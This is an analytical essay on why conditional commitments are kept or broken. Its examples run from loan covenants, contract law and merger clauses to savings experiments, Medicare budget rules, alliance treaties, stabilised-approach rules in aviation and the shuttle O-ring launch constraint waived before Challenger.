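Covenant breaches have become much less common. Griffin and colleagues found that 18 per cent of American public companies reported one during the 2001 recession, compared with around 5 per cent a year from 2012 to 2019. Over the longer period from 1997, the average number of financial covenants in a loan fell from about 2.75 to just over 1.5, and the gap between the tightest threshold and the borrower's actual figures roughly tripled. The breach rate measured by Saunders and colleagues rose to almost 20 per cent during the pandemic, interrupting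 the decline.

Griffin and colleagues compare a covenant to a medical test. A tighter threshold catches more of the companies that are in trouble, but it also raises more false alarms, each of which costs money to investigate and negotiate. The table applies rates close to their estimates for the late 1990s and for 2019 to 1,000 hypothetical companies, 40 of them in distress.

| | Tight covenants | Loose covenants |
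|---|---|---|
| Distressed companies in breach (out of 40) | 28 | 20 |
| Healthy companies in breach (out of 960) | 48 | 5 |
| All breaches | 76 | 25 |

Looser covenants raise 43 fewer false alarms but miss eight more companies in distress. Loosening them is worthwhile if missing a distressed company costs less than about 5.4 times as much as a false alarm.

When a company went bankrupt without having reported a breach in the previous year, its creditors recovered roughly 10 cents less on each dollar they were owed, a large loss given that the average recovery was 54 cents. But Griffin and colleagues attribute only 14 per cent of the fall in breaches to more missed cases of distress. They attribute 61 per cent to fewer false alarms and the rest to a decline in distress. Contracts loosened as public companies became larger and their loans were more often spread among many investors, who find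 it expensive to renegotiate. The researchers think easy credit and optimistic investors also explain part of the loosening after 2012.

The change has gone furthest in leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt or weak credit ratings. Lenders once tested these borrowers' finances every quarter. Under the newer "covenant-lite" loans, a financial limit applies only when the borrower wants to do something specific, such as take on more debt. Covenant-lite loans grew from just over 10 per cent of the market in 2007 to more than 80 per cent in 2020, according to *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*. *The Covenant Divide*, published in the trade publication ABF Journal, put the share of large leveraged loans without regular tests at roughly 90 per cent through the third quarter of 2025, but reported that lenders to smaller companies still insist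 on regular tests.

*High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* found that the weaker covenants still affect investment long before a company defaults. But crossing the limit only stops the borrower from taking certain actions and doesn't allow the lender to recall the loan. Competition between lenders also seems to be weakening some of the remaining quarterly tests. Bloomberg Law's *Dealmaking Competition Erodes Junk Loans' Last Line of Defense* (2026) describes an analysis of more than a hundred leveraged loans from 2024 and 2025 by the rating agency Moody's, which found that some of these tests had become increasingly permissive. Commercial pressure can therefore weaken a conditional commitment when the parties write it, years before anyone has to follow it.

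### When courts release a party

A waiver needs the other side's consent. If the other side refuses, a party may ask a court to release it from its obligation because circumstances have changed, but courts do so only in narrow cases.

In the English case of *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), Caldwell had agreed to let Taylor use a London music hall for four concerts. Fire destroyed the hall less than a week before the first one, and neither side was to blame. Taylor sued for the money he had spent on preparations. The court released both men from the contract, on the ground lawyers call impossibility, because they had assumed the hall would still exist.

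*Krell v Henry* (1903) went a step further. Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use rooms on Pall Mall on the two days of Edward VII's coronation processions. The king fell ill and officials postponed the processions. Henry could still have used the rooms, but the Court of Appeal held that he didn't owe the unpaid £50 because watching the processions was the foundation of the contract, a principle known as frustration of purpose. In the same year, the court refused to release a man who had hired a steamboat to see the king review the fleet and to take passengers on a cruise around it. The king's illness had stopped the review, but the fleet was still there and the man could have taken the cruise.

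American law has a somewhat broader rule for sellers of goods. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, excuses a seller if an event has made performance "impracticable" and both parties had assumed that the event wouldn't happen. A seller who can still deliver part of the goods must divide them fairly among its customers and tell them about the shortage. Under the official comment, increased cost alone doesn't excuse a seller unless it comes from an unforeseen event that changes the essential nature of the performance. A rise or collapse in market prices doesn't qualify either, because people often make contracts to protect themselves against price changes.

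After the Suez Canal closed in 1956, courts had to decide how much extra cost a party must bear to keep a contract. A seller had agreed to ship groundnuts from Sudan to Hamburg, and the longer route around Africa roughly doubled the freight charge. In *Tsakiroglou v Noblee Thorl*, the House of Lords held that the seller should have shipped them anyway. In *Transatlantic Financing v United States* (1966), an American appeals court similarly held that a shipowner carrying wheat from Texas to Iran had to bear the cost of the detour, which added about $44,000 to a voyage priced at about $306,000.

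A party facing a much larger loss occasionally wins relief. In *Alcoa v Essex* (1980), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania rewrote the price in a long-term aluminium contract because Alcoa stood to lose more than $60 million under the agreed formula. The parties settled while the appeal was pending, and few American courts have followed the decision.

German judges have clearer authority to adjust a contract. The courts developed the rule after the hyperinflation of the early 1920s made debts fixed in marks almost worthless, and the legislature wrote it into section 313 of the Civil Code in 2002. It applies if the circumstances on which the contract rests have changed seriously since the parties signed, and the parties would have made a different contract, or none, if they had foreseen the change. It must also be unreasonable to hold one party to the original terms, given how the contract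 and the law divide the risks. That party can then demand an adjustment, and can end the contract only if an adjustment is impossible or unreasonable.

In January 2022 the German Federal Court of Justice applied the section to a clothing shop that a pandemic order had closed for about a month. A lower court had halved the shop's rent for that month. The Federal Court agreed that the tenant might deserve a reduction, but sent the case back because the lower court had not considered the shop's actual losses or any state aid or insurance payments it had received. Even under this more flexible rule, a party has to show how badly the change has hurt it.

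These rules are all meant for risks that the contract didn't address, so they leave little room to excuse someone from a conditional commitment. If a company promises to do something when a certain event occurs, it can hardly argue later that it never considered the event. It might still argue that the response had become impossible or its cost wholly disproportionate, but the Suez cases show how much a court may expect a party to bear.

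A party without a legal excuse can still break the contract and pay damages, and some economists and lawyers think it often should. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to sell a machine for $100,000 to a buyer who values it at $110,000, and someone else then offers $150,000. If the manufacturer takes the new offer and pays the first buyer $10,000 for the lost gain, the first buyer is no worse off and the machine goes to the person who values it most. Richard Posner did much to popularise this argument for "efficient breach". Critics reply that damages often leave the victim worse off, because courts exclude losses that are hard to prove and American courts usually don't award legal fees. The manufacturer could also have asked the first buyer for a release and shared the extra profit. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that the law shouldn't encourage people to treat a promise as an option to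 perform or pay. The case for efficient breach also depends on measuring the loss and compensating whoever suffers it, so it is weak for promises that protect many strangers from a disaster.

### Clauses for leaving a merger

Companies often sign a merger agreement months before they complete the merger. The agreement usually has a clause that lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change", also called a material adverse effect, in the meantime. The clause rarely specifies how large the change must be. The buyer normally can't withdraw because of a general risk, such as a recession, unless it hurts the target much more than its competitors. If the buyer declares that the condition has been met and the target disputes this, a court decides. In the United States that is often the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law.

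Tyson Foods, a chicken producer, agreed on 1 January 2001 to buy the meatpacker IBP for about $3.2 billion. IBP's first-quarter earnings then fell 64 per cent from a year earlier, and it had accounting problems at a subsidiary. Tyson called off the purchase in March, and IBP sued to enforce it. In *IBP v Tyson* (2001), the Delaware court held that a buyer could rely on the contract's material adverse effect clause only if an unknown event substantially threatened the target's earning power for a "durationally-significant" period. One poor quarter wasn't enough, particularly in a business Tyson knew was cyclical. The court concluded that Tyson had mainly come to regret the deal, and ordered it to complete the purchase.

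For years afterwards, no Delaware court found that a target's decline was serious enough to release a buyer, until *Akorn v Fresenius* (2018). Fresenius, a German health-care company, had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's main products then faced unexpected competition. Its revenue fell by about a quarter in 2017, its operating profit disappeared, and after a full year there was no sign of recovery. Fresenius also received anonymous letters about Akorn's quality controls, and the investigation that followed found serious problems with the reliability of Akorn's data. The court estimated that these problems reduced Akorn's value by about $900 million, or 21 per cent.

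The judge released Fresenius because the decline was deep and lasting and came mainly from Akorn's own business. Akorn had also broken its promise to keep operating in the ordinary way. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision. Fresenius, like Tyson, may have been glad to get out of the deal, but the court had to decide only whether the condition had been met.

When a court decides independently whether a contract's condition has been met, false claims become riskier, but the parties can still bargain over how it might rule. In September 2020 the luxury group LVMH tried to leave its agreement to buy the jeweller Tiffany, arguing among other things that the pandemic had caused a material adverse effect. Tiffany sued, and before the trial they cut the price from $135 to $131.50 a share. The cut saved LVMH about $425 million, less than 3 per cent of the original price. Earlier rulings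 had made it hard for a buyer to win, which may be why LVMH settled for so little.

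## Savings deposits, budget triggers and alliance promises

Tiffany could hold LVMH to the merger agreement because Tiffany was a party to it. Many conditional commitments have no other party who can enforce them, because people and governments make them to control their own later conduct. Whether these commitments last depends largely on who can undo them. A saver who locks her money in a bank can't get it out just by changing her mind, but a legislature can cancel its own rule with a vote. A government can ignore an alliance treaty because no court can make it fight for an ally.

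### Savers and smokers

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a locked savings account with a small rural bank in the Philippines. The saver chose a date or a target amount and couldn't withdraw anything until she reached it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its main benefit was the restriction. The bank offered the account to 710 clients chosen at random, and 202 of them (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the account than in the control group. The difference was about four-fifths of their initial savings, though the estimate is imprecise.

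The bank enforced the lock, so savers couldn't break that part of the commitment. But further deposits were optional, and about half of the savers made none after opening the account. Sixty-two savers chose a target amount, which is the stronger commitment because the money stays locked until they have saved the rest. Only six reached their target within the year. All six then put their savings into a new locked account, so they seem to have valued the restriction.

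*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial of a harsher contract with the same bank. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity. Of 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 signed. Six months after the first test, when nobody had any money at stake, the researchers gave a surprise test. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9 to 15 per cent passed, depending on how the researchers treated those who missed the test.

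Of the 83 smokers who signed, 54 still failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Only 14 of the 29 who passed did so again at the surprise test. One woman, who worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, told the researchers that fear of losing her savings had helped her resist, but she began smoking again after the programme ended.

The average effect may also be smaller than estimated. A gain of 3.4 percentage points among 781 people means about 27 extra quitters, but only 21 of the people who signed passed the surprise test. Either chance inflated the estimate, or the offer helped some smokers who turned it down.

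*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) describes an experiment at another Philippine bank. The bank helped people plan for an expense such as school fees, and offered a random half of them an account that made the plan binding. Those who opened one chose their own penalty for defaulting and had to make regular deposits, usually every week. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, gave their penalty to charity and returned the rest. More than half of those who opened an account defaulted.

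| | Locked savings | Savings by instalment | Smoking deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 202 of 710 | 114 of 423 | 83 of 781 |
| At stake | Access to the savings | For most, 150 or 250 pesos | All deposits, about 550 pesos on average |
| Succeeded | 6 of the 62 with a target amount, within a year | 51 of 114 completed the plan | 29 of 83 passed at six months |
| Average effect of the offer | 411 pesos more saved after a year | 429 pesos more saved by the goal date | 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass the surprise test |

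All three offers helped on average, although most people who accepted the two riskier contracts lost money. The average gain in John's experiment came from a minority who saved a lot. John also offered some people a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and it raised average savings by only 148 pesos. Requiring regular deposits therefore seems to have made the commitment more effective for people who could keep it, but also more expensive for those who couldn't.

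### Why people choose penalties that are too low

Bad luck doesn't explain most of the defaults in John's experiment. Of the 63 defaulters, 35 never made another deposit after the first, and only ten defaulted after making more than five. Defaults would have been spread over the life of the savings plans if illness or lost income had been the main cause. In a later survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 3 per cent a week, which is too low to explain so many early defaults. The account had an escape clause for medical emergencies, deaths in the family, moves and natural disasters, but nobody used it.

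John's explanation is that people knew they were prone to temptation but underestimated how strong it would be. Suppose making a deposit means giving up 100 units of enjoyment on the day it is due and gaining 120 later. When that day comes, a woman counts later benefits at half their value, so the 120 feels like 60 and she needs a penalty of at least 40 to make her save. But she expects to count later benefits at 80 per cent, which would make the 120 feel like 96. She therefore chooses a penalty of 4, thinking it will be enough, but fails to make the deposit and incurs the penalty.

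A woman who knows herself better may decide not to sign. She knows she needs a penalty of 40, and that she will have to pay it if she falls ill and can't make the deposit. She gains 20 if the plan works, so it isn't worth signing if her chance of illness is above one in three. The first woman thinks she is risking only 4, so she would sign unless that chance was above five in six. An offer like this will therefore tend to attract people who underestimate their own weakness.

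The choices people made fit this account. Eighty per cent of savers chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. John had asked people about their patience and how strongly temptation affected them. Among those whose answers showed a bias toward the present, people who reported more temptation were less likely to open the account and chose higher penalties if they opened one. But the comparison of penalties included only 109 savers, and some may have mistaken the bank's minimum for a recommendation.

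Raising the minimum would help some people and hurt others. With a minimum of 40, the first woman would either save or decide not to sign, and she would be better off either way. With a minimum of 20, she might still sign and fail to save, losing 20 instead of 4.

Smokers who passed the first test had an average of about 1,080 pesos at stake, compared with 277 for those who failed. This doesn't prove that larger stakes helped, because smokers who were managing to stop had less reason to fear losing further deposits. John's review of other experiments has a clearer example, in which data-entry workers could choose a contract where they set a target and the researchers set the penalty for missing it, which was half the day's pay. Those who chose it set modest targets and met them 97 per cent of the time.

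Failing to keep a commitment isn't always a net loss. Giné and colleagues suggest that some smokers may have used the contract to make a serious attempt, knowing that a failed attempt can make later success more likely. Several who failed said they had spent less on cigarettes. But many of the savers who defaulted had stopped after a single deposit, so they paid the penalty and gained little from the contract.

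### The doctors' fees that Congress wouldn't cut

A legislature has no equivalent of a bank to enforce its commitments. In 1997 the United States Congress created the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula to limit spending on doctors by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare already had a schedule of fees for each service, but lawmakers worried that this alone wouldn't restrain total spending (Hahn and Mulvey, 2013, *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*). The formula set a yearly target for spending on doctors, roughly in line with national income per person. If spending went over the target, Medicare had to reduce fees in later years until it had recovered the excess.

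Spending first exceeded the target in 2002, and fees fell by 4.8 per cent. Congress never let another cut under the formula take effect. Between 2003 and April 2014 it passed 17 laws to override the formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). Some lasted two years and others a single month. Three times in 2010, an override expired before Congress had passed the next one. Medicare has to wait two weeks before paying an electronic claim, so the first two lapses did no harm, but after the third Congress had to restore the fees retroactively.

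Each override made the formula harder for Congress to follow. The original law allowed fees to change by no more than about 7 per cent in a year, so the excess would have taken longer and longer to recover. But from the end of 2006, Congress wrote into each override that once it expired, fees should fall as if it had never existed, so the postponed cuts came due all at once. Medicare's actuaries put the cut due in January 2012 at 27.4 per cent. By early 2015, according to Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR*, doctors faced a cut of 21.2 per cent in April unless Congress acted again. Hardly anyone would defend a cut of that size, although one of 4.8 per cent had been tolerable.

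*Fast Facts*, published by the conservative campaign group Heritage Action, attributes the overrides to the fear that doctors would stop accepting Medicare patients. The formula also gave individual doctors little reason to economise, because it would have cut everyone's Medicare fees by the same percentage, however many tests they ordered.

Congress kept the formula for so long partly because its accounting made repeal look like a large new expense. Its budget office had to assume that every scheduled cut would take effect, even after Congress had cancelled them for a decade. In July 2012 the office estimated that holding fees level for ten years would cost about $273 billion. By February 2013 it had lowered the estimate to $138 billion, mainly because spending on doctors had grown more slowly than expected. Three congressional committees approved repeal bills that year, but Congress couldn't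 agree on how to pay for one. The American Medical Association's *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR* records that Congress repealed the formula in 2015 and set fixed updates to fees.

The formula may still have saved some money. Heritage Action argues that it restrained health spending because Congress usually paid for each override with savings elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful, because Congress didn't offset every override and each of the override laws also included other new spending. Even if Heritage Action is right, the savings came from having to pay for overrides rather than from cutting doctors' fees, which Medicare did in only one of the years when the formula required it.

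### The budget cuts that took effect

The Budget Control Act of 2011 also relied on automatic cuts, and these did take effect. The act created a committee of twelve members of Congress, six from each party, to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress didn't pass a plan that saved at least $1.2 trillion, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013, with half of them falling on defence. The cuts were supposed to be so unwelcome that both parties would compromise to avoid them. The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress later postponed the cuts by two months, and on 1 March 2013 President Obama signed the order putting them into effect, which reduced that year's spending by about $85 billion.

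Under both laws, officials calculated the cuts and the government had to apply them unless Congress intervened, so that default can't explain why the outcomes differed. At the start of January 2013, for example, Congress passed the American Taxpayer Relief Act, which cancelled a 26.5 per cent cut in doctors' fees for the whole year but postponed the automatic budget cuts for only two months.

The two cases differed in whether the people who could stop the cuts agreed on an alternative. Both parties wanted to protect doctors' fees and could do so by freezing them, but they disagreed about how to replace the budget cuts. Democrats wanted to include higher taxes, and Republicans wanted savings from other programmes. Some Republicans also came to prefer the automatic cuts to any compromise they were likely to get. Schelling doubted threats of mutual harm because both sides would rather not carry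 them out once they had failed. After this threat failed, the budget cuts took effect anyway because stopping them required an agreement that the parties couldn't reach.

The two laws' cuts also fell on different people. The Medicare formula concentrated its cuts on one well-organised profession whose patients were older voters. The Budget Control Act spread its cuts over many programmes, exempted some of the most popular, such as Social Security pensions, and limited the cut to Medicare payments to 2 per cent. Doctors lost that 2 per cent, so Congress was willing to let their fees fall a little as part of a wider package.

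Congress acted quickly when the harm became more visible. In April 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave to save money, which delayed flights across the country. Within days Congress let the agency use other funds to bring them back to work. In December it agreed to restore about $63 billion of spending over the next two years, and it raised the spending limits again in 2015, 2018 and 2019. The automatic cuts therefore took effect two months late, and Congress then weakened them through a series of amendments.

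### The Bank of England's threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England said it wouldn't raise its interest rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. Unemployment was then 7.8 per cent, and the Bank expected the fall to take about three years. The guidance would lapse sooner if the Bank forecast inflation of 2.5 per cent or more in 18 to 24 months' time, if people began to expect high inflation in the longer term, or if low rates endangered the financial system.

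Unemployment fell much faster than the Bank had forecast. It was 6.9 per cent in official figures published in April 2014, but the Bank left its interest rate unchanged until August 2016, when it made a cut. It first raised the rate in November 2017.

The Bank kept its promise not to raise the rate while unemployment was above 7 per cent. Once unemployment fell below that level, the Bank was free to raise the rate but had no obligation to do so. Some borrowers and investors probably treated 7 per cent as the point at which rates would rise, and so relied on a commitment the Bank hadn't made.

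The episode is weak evidence that central banks keep commitments they have reason to break. Inflation was falling and the economy was still recovering, so the Bank had little reason to raise rates before unemployment reached 7 per cent. In February 2014, when unemployment was close to that level, the Bank also replaced the guidance with a less precise statement about the economy's remaining spare capacity.

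### Allies in wartime

Governments that sign a defence treaty promise to help each other if one is attacked. Each ally decides for itself whether the condition has been met, and no court can order it to fight. An ally that stays out may lose the trust of other governments, but it may avoid a ruinous war.

Estimates of how often allies keep these promises vary widely. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Sabrosky found that allies fought alongside their partners in only about a quarter of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties don't require allies to fight. Some require them only to stay neutral or consult, and others apply only to a particular enemy or region. They compared what allies did from 1816 to 1944 with what each treaty required, and found that allies had honoured about three-quarters of their commitments.

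Italy's conduct in the First World War shows how much the definition of a kept promise matters. Italy had a defensive alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in August 1914 on the ground that Austria-Hungary had started the war by attacking Serbia. A researcher who counts only whether allies fought together would record a failure, though someone who reads the treaty could reasonably conclude that Italy had no duty to fight. In May 1915 Italy renounced the alliance and declared war on Austria-Hungary, which is much harder to reconcile with the treaty.

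Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, used newer data, extended the period to 2003, and found that allies had honoured only about half of their commitments. The rate was about two-thirds before 1945 and little more than a fifth afterwards, so most of the gap between the two studies comes from the later wars. The smaller gap before 1945 presumably reflects changes in the data and in how the researchers classified cases.

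The low rate after 1945 doesn't necessarily mean that governments became less trustworthy. The Soviet Union didn't attack any member of NATO, the alliance between the United States, Canada and many European countries, during the Cold War. NATO's central promise therefore went untested, and the figures don't count it as kept even if members would have kept it. The treaty would also be hard to score, because it requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" when another is attacked, so a government that sent medical supplies could claim to have complied.

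Wars are a poor sample for judging how reliable alliances are, because attackers choose their targets. A government planning an invasion will prefer a country whose allies it expects to stay out of the war. The political scientist Alastair Smith developed this argument in the 1990s. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are reliable and that attackers can usually tell which. If they attack members of five reliable alliances and ten unreliable ones, allies keep their promises in five of the 15 wars, or 33 per cent, although 80 per cent of all the alliances are reliable.

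This bias is probably strongest for defence pacts, since their purpose is to discourage attacks. But governments can also withdraw from an alliance, or let it expire, when they no longer intend to fight for their partners. Some of the least reliable promises therefore end before a war can test them, which makes the record look better than it should. A government therefore cannot use either study's percentage as the probability that its own ally will come to its defence.

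## Stop rules in aviation and spaceflight

Airline crews decide on every flight whether the aircraft is fit to land, whereas governments rarely have to decide whether to fight for an ally. Airlines tell crews to abandon the landing if the aircraft's speed, rate of descent or position is outside fixed limits at a fixed height. Because the limits are numerical and aircraft record their own flight data, breaches of this rule are easier to count than breaches of most conditional commitments. NASA had a similar rule for the space shuttle: a serious unsolved fault was supposed to stop the next launch.

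### The stabilised approach

*Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airline trade association IATA, describes a series of "gates" on the descent to the runway. At each gate, the aircraft must have the right speed, rate of descent, engine power and flight path, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Under guidance from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, the approach must be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground when pilots rely on instruments, and by 500 feet in clear weather. If the aircraft exceeds even one limit, most airlines require a go-around, in which the crew adds power, climbs away and tries again. An aircraft that is 25 knots too fast at 500 feet on a clear day might well slow down in time, but the crew must still go around.

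In practice, crews nearly always land after an unstable approach. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Foundation, cites earlier studies in which 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and crews continued 95 to 97 per cent of those. At those rates, about 350 to 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would abandon only 10 to 20 of them. Organisations that tracked compliance privately reported similar rates to the project. But a couple of airlines reported close to 100 per cent compliance, so low compliance doesn't seem to be inevitable.

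Landings are more dangerous when the approach has broken the limits. In a 16-year Foundation study, 48 per cent of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had made an unstable approach. If 4 per cent of all approaches were unstable, an unstable one was about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end that way. A Boeing analysis that counted only aircraft running off the end of the runway implies a ratio of about 11. Both ratios are rough, because they combine figures from different sets of flights, and bad weather can cause both an unstable approach and an accident.

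### Why crews land anyway

To find out why crews continue unstable approaches, the project ran two anonymous online surveys, one of 2,340 pilots and one of 128 airline managers. Pilots described their most recent unstable approach and how they responded. Just over half had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around from one in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly chose which event these pilots described.

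| Pilots who had done both | Described a go-around | Described a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor view of the runway | 19% | 10% |
| Wind shear (a sudden change in wind) | 20% | 13% |
| Water, snow or other contamination on the runway | 12% | 6% |
| Rated the instability risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Influence of own experience (1 to 4) | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
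| Influence of commercial pressure (1 to 4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |

Choosing the event at random made the two groups of pilots similar, but not the flights they described. Crews seem to have gone around more often when conditions were bad, which suggests that they treated the limits as one factor among several. Pilots may also have remembered a landing as less risky because it ended well.

Pilots rated commercial pressure as a weak influence, although they may not have noticed or admitted all of it. Few feared punishment for going around. Among those who described a landing, 4 per cent said their company reprimanded pilots for go-arounds, while 45 per cent said it reprimanded them for unstable approaches. Colleagues seem to have had more influence. Pilots who described a go-around were about four times as likely as those who described a landing to recall a crew member prompting one. Fewer than half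 of those who described a landing said the crew had discussed going around, so in many cases nobody may have said aloud that the rule applied.

Blajev and Curtis also report that pilots found the limits unrealistic. In a separate exercise, pilots thought that an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and descent at around 500. A pilot writing in Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2* thinks most crews continue because they don't find the rules credible, and recalls landing after a late turn, sure that the aircraft would be stable by 400 feet. But disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because even the pilots who described landing leaned slightly toward agreement with their company's policy, averaging about 4.3 out of 6.

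A pilot's own experience gives little reason to stop landing from unstable approaches. Suppose that one such landing in 10,000 ends with the aircraft off the runway. A pilot who lands 300 times a year for 30 years, with 4 per cent of approaches unstable, makes 360 of these landings and has a 96 per cent chance of never having that accident. But pilots who described landing from an unstable approach tended to agree afterwards that they should have gone around, even though most rated the landing as normal, so complacency alone doesn't explain their decisions. Blajev and Curtis suggest that pilots don't anticipate this regret when deciding whether to land.

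An airline can see a risk that its individual pilots can't, because it has data from many thousands of landings. Yet only 42 per cent of the managers estimated their own company's compliance, and their estimates averaged 34 per cent, roughly ten times the industry rate. Many airlines had set their monitoring systems to report an approach only if it broke more than one limit, so a crew that broke only one might not be told. Most managers invited to take the survey didn't complete it, and those who did were probably more interested in the problem than the rest.

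### Whether to change the limits

Blajev and Curtis recommended changing the limits to exclude approaches with very little risk. They thought this would make crews more willing to obey the limits. It would also avoid some unnecessary go-arounds, which have dangers of their own. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

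Their report gives the example of an airline that requires a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could agree before descending to allow ten seconds, provided there was a set margin of spare runway. The limit would stay at seven seconds on a short, wet runway. In Premium on Safety (2020), Curtis described a looser version that would let a crew slightly outside the guidance continue if they reasonably expected to meet it at the next gate.

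Moving a limit closer to what crews already do risks legitimising non-compliance, but it could give more protection than keeping a limit they ignore. If the industry loosens a limit after crews have ignored it for years, they may expect the next one to move as well. A "reasonable expectation" test also leaves the decision to the people who have been too willing to continue. But suppose 400 approaches in 10,000 break the present limits and crews abandon 3 per cent of them. The rule then prevents 12 landings. If new limits covered only the 100 most dangerous approaches and crews obeyed half the time, the rule would prevent 50.

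Nobody knows whether compliance would rise that much. The project's own reviewers wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the new limits, which seems right. The ten-second allowance is safer than Curtis's looser version because the crew agrees to it before the pressure of the landing and can't extend it on the way down.

The project also recommended automatic alerts when a crew broke a limit, so that no one would have to interpret the instruments or challenge a captain. Blajev and Curtis thought these might be the most effective single measure. They also wanted airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

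It is unclear whether crews have become more compliant since then. OPSGROUP, which publishes news for flight crews and operators, described an IATA bulletin that found far more unstable approaches in 2020 than in earlier years. OPSGROUP also cited an estimate that crews flying on instruments still continued 97 per cent of unstable approaches. Comparable industry-wide figures for 2024 to 2026 are hard to find, and writers often repeat the older estimates, so the 97 per cent figure isn't good evidence about current practice.

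### The shuttle's launch constraint

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, with the second as a backup. The designers didn't expect gas to touch either ring, but after the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced how NASA came to waive a safety requirement for the joint. NASA required most shuttle systems to survive a single failure. In December 1982 its Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had flexed under pressure, so the joint no longer met the requirement. On 28 March 1983 L. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed a waiver, and the next shuttle flew a week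 later. Two NASA officials said he had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

On 25 June 1985 Thiokol opened a joint near the nozzle of a shuttle booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring had never sealed, and gas had also eroded the backup. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, and Marshall's problem assessment committee imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a problem this serious was supposed to stop launches until engineers had solved it or had good reason to conclude it wouldn't occur on the next flight.

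Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, from 29 July 1985 to 12 January 1986. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant presenting the data at the review before each flight and checking that any damage was within earlier experience. On that interpretation, the constraint did not require flights to stop.

He did have a technical argument. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints by forcing air into them, and he believed that putty in the failed joint had hidden a faulty ring. A higher test pressure would expose such a fault, but it also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle joints had been damaged on 12 per cent of flights at the original pressure, 56 per cent after the first increase and 88 per cent after the second. Five of the six flights came back with signs of heat or gas damage in those joints, and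 on the last two gas had again got past a first ring.

The people who might have overruled Mulloy didn't know about the constraint. The commission found no mention of it or the waivers in any briefing for the flight reviews. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's finding that Jesse Moore, who headed the top review panel, didn't know that Mulloy had imposed the constraint and then waived it.

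By December, Marshall wanted to clear old problems from its tracking system. Thiokol asked to close this one while its engineers were still looking for a solution. When asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 an entry in the system recorded the problem as closed, which they called a mistake. Challenger launched five days later and broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Mulloy said he had waived the constraint for that flight too, but the commission found no record of a waiver.

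The leak that destroyed Challenger was in a joint between two booster segments, but the launch constraint concerned the nozzle joint. Obeying the constraint would still have stopped the launches, and the investigation might have reached the other joints. The damage found in June had already cast doubt on the engineers' calculations for both joints, because the failed ring had lost 0.171 inches to erosion and they had predicted no more than 0.090.

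### How waivers became routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years in the archives for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she first looked for broken rules as evidence of misconduct. She concluded instead that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises her explanation, the "normalization of deviance", as a gradual redefinition of anomalies as normal.

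In Vaughan's account of the "normalization of deviance", engineers found unexpected damage to the shuttle, studied it and decided that the risk was acceptable. After the shuttle flew and came back, they judged the next flight against that experience, so similar damage no longer seemed alarming and slightly worse damage was easier to accept. The commissioner Richard Feynman described the same reasoning as "a kind of Russian roulette". Blajev and Curtis apply Vaughan's term to pilots, for whom landing from an unstable approach has become normal.

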